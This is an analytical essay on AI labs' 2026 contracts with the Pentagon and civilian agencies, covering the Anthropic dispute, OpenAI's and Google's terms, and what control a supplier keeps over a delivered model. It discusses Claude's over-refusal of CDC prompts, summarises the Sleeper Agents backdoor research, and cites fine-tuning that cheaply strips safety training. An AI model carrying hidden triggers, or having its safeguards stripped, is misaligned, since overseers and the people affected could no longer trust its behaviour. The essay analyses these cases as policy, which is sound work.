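OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. If every lab had the same minimum limits, the Pentagon could not have obtained looser terms by switching suppliers. By April the request seemed to have had little effect, since Google's reported terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not insist on them.

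OpenAI's agreement also hurt Anthropic, which it was meant to help. thezvi believed that Altman wanted to calm the dispute, but thought that signing within three days had undermined Anthropic's position. Before February 27, the Pentagon could point only to xAI as a lab ready to accept its terms for classified work. Afterwards it could also point to OpenAI, a leading lab that claimed the same red lines as Anthropic.

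### The clause for civilian agencies

GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed harsher terms than the Pentagon's in early 2026 and then retreated. Its March draft combined an "any lawful use" license with a ban on policy-based refusals. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read that ban as covering a supplier's filters. The terms would also have affected labs that sold only through resellers, because the draft made the prime contractor responsible for the compliance of any company whose AI it used.

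The March draft did let an agency and its supplier agree to revise the license paragraph for a particular order. A lab could therefore have kept a red line, but only with each agency's consent.

When GSA dropped the license in June, it also limited agencies to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring. That wording suggests that an agency buying the ordinary commercial version could not use the clause to demand one with fewer safeguards. Will's list of the changes GSA made between June and the final text in October does not include restoring the license.

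The clause is now in force as a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply at once and keep until it withdraws the policy or writes it into regulation. GSA could still restore the license in the formal rulemaking, which is yet to come and will include another round of public comment. The June draft let agencies suspend a model until the supplier had fixed its performance problems, while the final version lets them suspend it at any time. Agencies can also test models for bias, safety and any other factor the government chooses. An official who dislikes a model's refusals can therefore stop using the model, which is much milder than forcing the supplier to remove the refusals.

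Unlike the Pentagon, GSA asked for public comments, so companies and their lawyers could object to the same wording without negotiating together. GSA received more than 75 comments in the summer round alone. Many objections concerned data rights and foreign components, so usage policies were not the only reason for the retreat. But public objections from many suppliers helped remove an "any lawful use" term, while labs bargaining alone and in secret with the Pentagon accepted one.

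Having several suppliers does not always hurt the lab that refused. On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A month earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon work. The civilian side of the government wanted Claude as one of its options and bought it without first requiring Anthropic to give up its two red lines.

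### Protest inside the labs

On April 27 more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, tried to stop the April agreement by sending Pichai a letter that asked him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not see how officials used its models on isolated networks, so no promise about use could be reliable. Google confirmed the deal the next day and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May.

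The 2018 Maven protest had drawn more than four times as many signatures, partly because more people knew what was happening. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues were unaware of the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating. The company had also shut down its internal social network. A third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation, and layoffs had weakened the threat of resignation.

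Google also had more to lose than in 2018. The Maven contract was small and about to expire, and the Pentagon let the company go without a penalty. By April 2026 Google was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's workforce of three million on unclassified networks, and it had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from much of its business. Google's rivals had already signed. In the inequality *k* + *g* > *v* + *p*, the value of the relationship (*v*) and the likely penalty (*p*) had both risen, while the goodwill a refusal would win from staff (*g*) had fallen. These changes happened at the same time, so the protest's failure doesn't show which mattered most.

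OpenAI's critics had more success than Google's employees. Its February agreement led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior member of staff. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company obtained the March 2 additions. Better wording could answer part of the critics' complaint without OpenAI giving up the contract, whereas Google could grant its employees' request only by turning the work down. The Pentagon also had a stronger reason to accommodate OpenAI in early March, because Claude was the only model running on its classified networks and the Pentagon had just announced that it would remove Claude.

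Google did decline one military project that year. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, and on February 11 it told the government that it was withdrawing. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that records show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google was already a large Pentagon supplier, and there is no sign that officials punished it for pulling out.

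That suggests that a contractor can still decline to build a particular weapon, at least when it does so quietly, gives a neutral reason and leaves other companies in the contest. The refusal became public on the day Google confirmed its classified agreement, and only because someone showed Bloomberg the records. The refusal covered one product, and Google's reported terms for Gemini would not let it veto a similar use of the model by the Pentagon.

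## Who controls the model's behavior after delivery

Google could leave the drone contest because its engineers had not yet built anything for it. A lab that has already delivered a general-purpose model can refuse a use only if it can see what officials do with the model, change how the model behaves, or switch it off. The best evidence on whether a lab keeps any of these powers comes from the lawsuits over Anthropic, because the government at first argued that the company had kept too much control.

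### What Anthropic can do once Claude Gov is installed

Under Secretary Michael's memorandum of March 2, 2026 raised the risks that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation and that Claude might "drift", meaning get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, responded in a sworn declaration, which the government did not rebut. According to the facts in Judge Lin's ruling, a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade on its own.

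The government gave up its original claim within weeks. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in future updates. At a hearing that day, a government lawyer conceded that he had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, S&P Global reported. He said an audit was under way, but by the time Lin ruled in August, the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

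Because Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it or see how officials use it, the company could not interfere in an operation or enforce its own red lines.

The table compares Claude Gov with the version that businesses buy and with the arrangement that OpenAI describes for its own classified work.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's stated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Standard safety training | Safety training, with fewer refusals | Safety training; no "guardrails off" models |
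| Filters and monitors | Detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores only | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| What the lab can see | Activity that its safeguards detect | Neither prompts nor scores | Depends on what its cleared staff may read |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic can change its safeguards | Only by supplying a new model, which the customer must approve | OpenAI can update its filters |

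### What OpenAI would need in order to detect a breach

OpenAI said it initially stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It now argues that its cloud-based filters, called classifiers, let it "independently verify" that officials stay within its red lines. If the system works as OpenAI describes, it gives the company far more control than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Several conditions would have to hold for the system to catch an analyst who wants a list of everyone at a political rally.

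The classifier would need enough context to recognize the request. Other software may already have turned the phone records into rows of code numbers and coordinates, so the model is asked only to group points on a map by place and time and is not told whose phones they are.

An alert would then have to reach someone at OpenAI who was allowed to read it. A security clearance alone does not give an employee access to every classified program. The employee also needs a work-related reason to see the material, and the government decides who has one. The most sensitive uses would tend to be visible to the fewest OpenAI employees. An employee who found a breach could not freely describe it to executives or lawyers without clearances, who would have to decide whether to end the contract.

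The number of alerts matters too. Suppose officials send a million requests a day and ten of them are breaches. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them real. Cleared staff would have to read them all, or the company would have to raise the threshold and miss more breaches. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who reads the alerts, how many there are or what the readers may do with them.

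OpenAI's design is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. A supplier that can update filters on a running system can, at least in principle, block answers in the middle of an operation. Michael called that an unacceptable threat in Anthropic's case, although Anthropic had no such power. A few days earlier, the Pentagon had signed with OpenAI, which says it does have that power. Either the contract limits OpenAI's filters more than the company's description suggests, or the Pentagon's objection was never mainly technical. Lin thought Anthropic differed only in whether officials trusted it.

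### How government work reaches into training

Unlike filters, which sit around a model, training changes the model itself. Government customers have directly affected training, as the lower refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Gov shows. OpenAI says it is still unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. The two positions are closer than they look, because a lab can train a model to refuse less without removing every safeguard, and neither company has published refusal rates for its government models.

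A commercial model's caution can hinder an agency's work, as when Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The most likely reason is that a disease investigator and someone planning to poison people can ask similar questions about a dangerous pathogen. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons. But the court record does not include the prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

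According to Anthropic, the fix was meant to let the CDC use Claude "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". During its contract talks with the Pentagon, the company wrote that the problem was "now almost resolved". The public record does not show whether the fix changed a filter, gave the model new instructions or replaced the model. No principle seems to have been at stake, since Anthropic did not want to keep the CDC from doing its job.

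Government lawyers nonetheless raised the incident repeatedly in court. Lin gave it little weight because nothing suggested that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless. But the refused prompts were presumably among the blocked government tasks that Judge Katsas counted against Anthropic. His opinion gives labs a reason to remove trained refusals from any model that officials may use, including refusals they would rather keep and adjust case by case.

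The government had by then begun to set general conditions on training. On July 23, 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its awards to the four labs, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

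The White House budget office issued the purchasing guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies were to ask vendors for documents such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and to give users a way to report biased answers. The order discouraged demands for model weights and allowed for exceptions in national security systems. A lab can therefore meet much of the requirement by disclosing what it has already done, without retraining its model.

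The order is about bias and does not mention refusals to assist with surveillance or weapons, but Trump and Hegseth used its vocabulary when they criticized such refusals. When Trump cut Anthropic off in February 2026, he called it a "woke company", and Hegseth wrote that the military would not be hostage to the "ideological whims of Big Tech". Neither man relied on the order, and a court might well reject the claim that declining to track Americans is a partisan judgment. But an official who wants a refusal removed could now describe it as an ideological bias, and the contract would lend that description some support.

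### The argument about successive versions

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about how much Anthropic's inability to change a delivered model matters, given that the Pentagon will soon want a new one. Before hearing the case, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models, or updates to them, before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker expected the technical case against Anthropic to fail if the judges read the evidence as Lin had. That prediction was wrong because the majority focused on what Anthropic does before delivery.

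Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May argument, Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the idea of a kill switch, since the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The hearing also covered what the military would need in three months, when AI would be "totally different from the AI of today". According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The opinion, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, turned this into a general argument that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

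A buyer that needs a new version every few months depends on its supplier's continued goodwill. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". This was a prediction about a company the Pentagon no longer trusted, as Anthropic had held to the same two limits throughout. The prediction was not absurd, since a lab may well find new things it does not want its models to do as they become more capable.

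Lin answered that the buyer can test each version before using it, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers already do. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. Lin found no evidence that this testing would miss a flaw Anthropic had introduced. She reasoned that a worry about a future version could hardly be an emergency when the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

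Her answer is convincing when the refusal is open. If a lab trains a new version to reject targeting requests, testers who send it some will find out within hours, and the Pentagon can keep the old version or buy from someone else.

Testing offers weaker protection against deliberate sabotage, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own staff. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never used the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model. The Pentagon therefore has some reason to doubt that testing can clear a model completely. But the same doubt applies to every lab, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier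 than any other "black box" model, so excluding one company would do little if hidden triggers were the real concern.

Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new models also weakens Lin's answer. *when the court said orwellian the pentagon anthropic ruling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the reasoning in his January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department in that much of a hurry will test less thoroughly and find it harder to stay on an old version while it argues with a supplier.

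The Pentagon could get around a model's refusals by modifying the model itself. Trope describes a strategy of acquiring intellectual property rights that would let the department modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the contractor's participation. With such rights and a copy of the weights, officials could train refusals away with very little work. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, was enough to undo the safety training of an OpenAI model. A lab that wants its trained refusals to last therefore has to keep the weights, or at least the right to alter them, out of the sale. The department would still need the labs to build the next generation of models.

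### Which technical refusals survive

Anthropic lost the power to monitor officials' use of its model, and to cut off that use, when it moved onto government networks. A supplier can keep live filters if it runs the system and its contract protects its control of them, as OpenAI says its contract does. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, so it still has filters but can't use them to refuse the government.

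Trained refusals last longest of a lab's controls over a delivered model. But the customer has tested and accepted the model, so the remaining refusals are mostly ones it can tolerate. The Pentagon isn't hindered by a model that refuses to help make biological weapons, since the United States has renounced them. A refusal to help design nuclear weapons is more of a problem, because government laboratories do that work lawfully.

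Anthropic's two red lines would be even harder to build into the model. As with surveillance, the model lacks context about how its work on weapons will be used. When it sorts images of vehicles, for example, it cannot tell whether an officer will review its answer before a missile launches. Training could make it decline whenever it was unsure, but it would then also decline much of the ordinary intelligence work the Pentagon bought it for. That may be why Anthropic left both limits in the contract, where it could not enforce them.

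A lab has the most control over models it has not yet trained. It can decline to teach the next version a skill, such as steering a weapon without a human operator, and the government cannot add that skill by testing the model or changing its filters. This kind of refusal takes effect slowly, because officials can keep using a capable model they already have, as the Pentagon did with Claude. It also stops working once another lab is willing to do the training.

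## The argument that partnership gives a lab influence over safety

A lab that can no longer watch its model or switch it off may still persuade the officials who use it. Executives at three labs have defended their government work partly on this ground. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms but wrote that Anthropic's "strong preference" was to keep serving the department with its two limits in place. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the military would need AI and that he hoped to "help de-escalate things". Two days later he called a good relationship between the government and AI companies "critical over the next couple of years", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn,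 2026). The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reports that Kent Walker, who runs global affairs for Google's parent company, wrote to staff that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

None of them spelled out the whole argument. In full, it runs as follows:

1. The military will use AI whether or not a particular lab supplies it.
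2. A supplier knows things about the model, and sees things about its use, that outsiders cannot.
3. Officials listen to their suppliers.
4. A lab that has become a supplier will still object when it matters.
5. The influence a lab gains is worth more than the refusals it gives up.

The argument needs every step. If officials do not listen, for example, it makes no difference what the lab knows.

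### Would the military use AI anyway?

The history of other suppliers supports this step. Project Maven continued with other companies after Google left. Walker pointed out that every government can already run open-source AI on its own computers. By the time Google signed its classified agreement, OpenAI and xAI had signed theirs, so a refusal by Google in April 2026 would have had little effect on whether the Pentagon had a capable model on its classified networks.

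A refusal by the leading supplier can still cause delay. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, and the NSA got permission to keep buying from Anthropic because it had no quick substitute. Delay can help a lab a great deal if it objects that a technology isn't ready. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons for that reason, so a year's delay might have given him much of what he wanted.

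This step also complicates the claim that officials listen. If the Pentagon can easily replace a lab, it loses little by ignoring the lab's advice. If it can't, it has reason to listen, but the lab's refusal would also have an effect. Labs with more influence therefore tend to have more power to refuse. Giving up that power in exchange for influence makes most sense when the Pentagon could replace the lab but would rather not go to the trouble.

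### What a supplier knows and what it sees

A lab knows its model better than its customers do, because its staff have watched the model fail in thousands of tests. Amodei's emails to the Pentagon relied on that knowledge. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could also see how the Pentagon used its model. thezvi, relying partly on private sources, wrote that Anthropic had engineers working alongside the military who could monitor queries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the company "does not have direct visibility" into the Pentagon's use. Both accounts may be true if individual engineers saw some queries on the customer's premises but could not report them to the company.

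OpenAI's answer to this problem is its cleared researchers, who are meant to follow how officials use the model and advise them on risks. Axios thought the Pentagon might resist this arrangement as too much company influence, but OpenAI's announced agreement includes it.

### The nuclear safeguards work

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, is the best documented case of a lab improving safety by working with the government. A company can't easily test whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because it isn't allowed to know most of them. In April 2024, the agency's experts began trying to get dangerous information out of a Claude model in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed no leading model had been used in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will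 share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of these tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. The agency couldn't hand over secrets to test the classifier, and the company had to protect its users' conversations, so they generated hundreds of artificial prompts and the agency checked that the classifier labeled them correctly.

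The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts in the test and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were worrying. In ordinary use almost no prompts are worrying, so the test contained too few harmless ones to measure false alarms well. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had not known it was running.

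Neither side could have built this method alone, and Anthropic offered it to other labs through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Officials' knowledge changed how Anthropic guards its commercial product, but the work gave Anthropic no say over what officials do with Claude. The work also began more than a year before Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon. It required clearances and secure computers, but a lab could do the same without dropping any usage restrictions.

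Such cooperation can also give a lab more to lose. The NNSA issued stop-work orders in 2026 after President Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic. If those orders covered the safeguards work, a dispute over the Pentagon's terms interrupted a project that made nuclear weapons harder to build.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, offers labs similar access without a sale. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In 2025, OpenAI reported fixing two security flaws that the center's testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. A lab that takes part can also influence the government by helping officials decide what to test for, and therefore what they regard as dangerous. That influence could serve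 the public or only the lab, but a lab doesn't need to be a defense contractor to have it.

### Do officials listen?

Altman told OpenAI staff on March 3, 2026 that the Pentagon would listen to the company's expertise about where its technology works, but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. An employee might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the operation in Venezuela, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026).

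If officials divided questions in this way, a supplier would have more influence over autonomous weapons, where the main worry is reliability, than over surveillance of Americans, which is mostly a question of law and values. The public record suggests the opposite. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and the department did not accept. The only limit a supplier is known to have won after signing, OpenAI's March 2 additions, concerned surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the additions a significant improvement but noted that they did nothing about autonomous weapons.

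The additions are nonetheless the strongest evidence that being a supplier helps, because no outsider could have amended the contract. But OpenAI did not get this wording in private talks before it signed. On the weekend after the signing, Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, told critics that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". By Monday the contract restricted how the department could use OpenAI's models on such data, though the department could still buy it.

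In between, customers started a boycott, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI safety researcher, publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Public anger gave OpenAI a reason to ask for different terms, and it was able to change them because it was a supplier.

OpenAI was equally clear in opposing the supply chain designation of Anthropic, but it failed to stop it. Altman called the designation "a very bad decision" and hoped the department would reverse it. He also offered a test of his own approach, saying that if the deal calmed relations between the department and the industry, "we will look like geniuses". Hegseth signed the formal determination anyway, though his department may have softened in ways outsiders can't see.

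That uncertainty affects every claim of private influence, because a lab would publish much the same statements whether or not it had talked officials out of bad ideas. Employees can hardly judge these claims any better. In Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, a DeepMind researcher said senior managers at Google had repeatedly told staff that the company would not give in to the Pentagon's demands and asked them to trust its leaders. Staff then learned of the agreement from news stories.

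OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of lab leaders, cloud companies and its own officials to discuss AI capabilities, privacy and national security. This would let the labs regularly give officials their views. But officials can listen fully and respectfully without changing their decisions, as a group of scientists found in 1949.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon 100 to 1,000 times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

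The General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on October 29 and 30, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years, but no member present would endorse such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, recommended an unqualified commitment never to build the bomb, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but would have made American restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge. The committee also recommended producing more bomb material and more weapons for use on the battlefield, so it was not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

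The advisers got an unusually good hearing. Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, passed their advice to President Truman in November. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) reported that three of the five commissioners, himself included, also opposed going ahead. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, then build the weapon if that failed and the military agreed. The commissioners also doubted that an all-out program could get the support it needed from scientists unless leading scientists backed the policy. That gave the advisers some leverage, since they could discourage colleagues from taking part.

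On January 31, 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the weapon would continue. The committee's report stayed secret for more than twenty years, so its members could not take their case to the public. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

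Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman of the General Advisory Committee because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb program, but the Atomic Energy Commission's new chairman refused, and Oppenheimer went on advising the program, according to *The Oppenheimer Case*. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* explains that he dropped his opposition after Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed how to make the bomb, largely because he thought the Soviets would build one anyway. The partnership argument starts from the same belief that a rival will build the technology anyway.

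In December 1953 the commission sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but one was that he had hampered work on the hydrogen bomb by not supporting it enthusiastically enough. Oppenheimer (1954) answered the charges that March in *Oppenheimer Replies*. In June the commission voted four to one to end his access to secrets. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, and denied that it was punishing his opinion on the bomb. Many scientists didn't believe the denial, and the Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022.

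The government had asked for his advice, and he gave it in confidence through the proper channel, but the charges against him still included it. In his memorandum against Anthropic, Michael similarly counted a question about a military use as a sign of hostility. In both cases, officials treated an adviser's doubts as a reason for distrust after relations had soured.

The comparison with a company fails in three ways. Oppenheimer could withhold only his own work, while a lab can refuse to supply its next model. The committee wanted to stop an entire weapon, whereas Anthropic asked for two exceptions in a contract that otherwise let the military do nearly everything it wanted, which should be easier to grant. Oppenheimer defended himself before a board chosen by the agency that accused him, while Anthropic could go to court and won part of its case.

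On the other hand, the scientists had no money at stake. A company that warns against a use may be protecting its reputation or trying to sell its own safeguards, so officials have more reason to discount its warning. The law also gave the committee a formal role, whereas a lab has only the access its customer chooses to give it.

### Will the lab still object?

Anthropic did object, at great expense, and Google quietly left a contest to build drone swarms, so becoming a supplier clearly doesn't stop a lab from ever objecting. It can make objecting more expensive, though. A lab that serves classified customers hires engineers with clearances, fits out secure offices and sets up a sales team. Those employees may lose their jobs if the contract ends, and the lab will also consult them about how bad a disputed use is. They may well be the best informed people to ask, but they are unlikely to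 be the most eager to end the contract.

The people most likely to object may also leave in protest, which leaves fewer objectors inside the company. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over how the company had handled its Pentagon agreement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a departed researcher describes spending months asking senior people with reputations for caring about AI ethics to act against Google's military deal, and says nearly all of them declined.

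OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged not to take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it "violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He had also told staff that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal, Fortune (2026) reported. thezvi found these promises hard to reconcile with Altman's position that OpenAI doesn't decide what the law allows. To refuse an order as unconstitutional, OpenAI would have to decide that it is, possibly against the view of the department's lawyers. As far as anyone outside knows, nothing has yet tested these promises.

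### What a lab gives up in exchange

The two years in which the Pentagon worked under Anthropic's limits are weak evidence of influence, because by Amodei's own account the limits had not held the military back. When Hegseth wanted them removed, the company's good service didn't change his mind.

The power to refuse uses of a model may matter more later than it does now. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large models are too big and slow to run on a drone. He worried more about precedent. Once companies have supplied general-purpose models for "all lawful purposes," he argued, it will be much harder to tighten those terms when the models are more capable. A lab that signs now is therefore giving up a power that will become more important, in exchange for influence that may shrink as rivals catch up. But a lab that officials have come to trust could instead gain more say over dangerous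 future systems. Anthropic's experience gives little support to that hope, though one lab's dispute with one defense secretary doesn't rule it out.

So far there is a strong case for cooperating with the government on safety but a weak one for giving up limits to do so. Neither the work on safeguards nor the model testing required a lab to give up limits. The March 2 additions came from a lab that had given some up, but they recovered part of what it had just conceded.

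### Public refusal and quiet advice

Some of Anthropic's supporters argue instead that it influenced policy more by refusing in public than any lab has by advising in private. Its dispute with the Pentagon prompted bills in Congress on the uses it had refused. The dispute also gave OpenAI's critics a standard to hold the company to, so the March 2 additions, which look like a success for partnership, were partly due to a competitor's refusal.

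The claim should be discounted somewhat, because a bill has no force until it becomes law. Amodei noted that the government's purchase of Americans' data had already drawn opposition from both parties in Congress, so some of the legislative interest predated his refusal. The refusal also led to the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which for now makes it riskier for any supplier to insist on limits. Public acts are also easier to trace than private ones, so a comparison of the two will tend to favor the public ones.

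Even after those discounts, public refusal has produced more visible results. But Anthropic's refusal attracted attention because the company already supplied a model that the military relied on and had a contract to lose. Hegseth's threats made the dispute front-page news. If a lab with no government work had announced the same two limits, hardly anyone outside the industry would have noticed. Selling to the government can therefore increase a lab's influence if the lab is willing to lose the sale.

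### Records that would settle the question

Most of the disagreement is about events that leave records, though the public cannot see them. These would be the most useful:

- Every draft and amendment of the labs' contracts, with dates and a note of which side proposed each change. They would show whether limits tend to grow or shrink as a relationship goes on.
- A log of the objections that lab staff raised to particular uses, and of what officials did next. A planned use that officials changed or dropped after an objection would be direct evidence of influence.
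- The filter records from classified systems, including how often a filter blocked a request and how often an official then had the filter loosened.
- The recommendations of the Pentagon's working group, set beside the department's later decisions.
- Comparisons between units that have a lab's engineers on hand and units that run an open model with no supplier involved. If the two use AI in the same way, having a supplier present makes little difference.

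The Pentagon's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees could examine this material and publish totals without describing any operation. The labs could do part of it themselves by reporting each year how many uses they objected to and how many of those objections changed anything.

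## Whether a supplier should have a say, and what Congress could settle

A lab's power to refuse is worth protecting only if a private company should have a say over lawful military uses. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, citing Reuters, reported the Pentagon's position that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations. If the Pentagon is right, a contract that weakens a lab's limits only returns the decision to the people who should be making it.

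### The case for leaving the decision to officials

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, has argued most extensively against giving suppliers a say. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarizes AFPI's claim that companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government. Thayer added that those terms belong to the people "most accountable to the American people", not to "profit-seeking corporations". Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but voters cannot remove the head of an AI lab who denied the military something it needed.

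This argument applies whether or not a particular limit is wise. Someone who admires Anthropic's two red lines might object to a supplier that withheld its model from the defense of Taiwan to protect its sales in China, or that refused to support a war because its founder disliked the president. A rule that gives Anthropic a say would also give those companies a say. Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea showed that one executive can decide whether an elected government's attack goes ahead.

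AFPI also argues that a vendor can unintentionally endanger an operation just by having the power to withhold a product, alter it or attach conditions to it. Anthropic could not alter a delivered model, but its conditions still mattered to planners because an officer would have to guess whether the company would regard a planned use as mass surveillance. With eight suppliers on classified networks, officers could have eight sets of rules to check.

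Congress has already accepted a similar argument about missile defense. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of the fiscal 2026 defense law that bars the Pentagon from buying the ability to shoot down missiles as a subscription and lets only federal employees and the armed forces decide whether to fire. Toh read it as a rebuff to SpaceX and other companies that had hoped to own such a system and license it to the government. Critics had feared that the owners could switch it off.

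Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse to sell to it, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

### The replies

Amodei conceded much of this when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. His defenders can reply that a lab withholding its product from one use leaves the decision with officials, who can go ahead without it.

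Sellers also routinely state what their products are not fit for. A truck maker that rates a truck for ten tons isn't interfering with the army's logistics. This argument applies well to autonomous weapons, because Anthropic knows how its models fail. But the army can still overload the truck at its own risk, whereas Anthropic prohibited the use outright. A lab that only wanted to warn the Pentagon could disclaim liability and let it choose. The best reason for a prohibition is that the people a faulty weapon kills by mistake never agreed to take the risk.

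The buyer can also go elsewhere. MeriTalk noted that the August ruling for Anthropic left the Pentagon free to end the relationship by lawful means, so the company's "veto" covered only its own product. Such a veto is strong only when rivals don't sell something comparable, as the Pentagon found in February 2026. This argument is awkward for the labs, though, because the more easily officials can switch suppliers, the less a refusal protects anyone, even if it keeps the lab itself from taking part.

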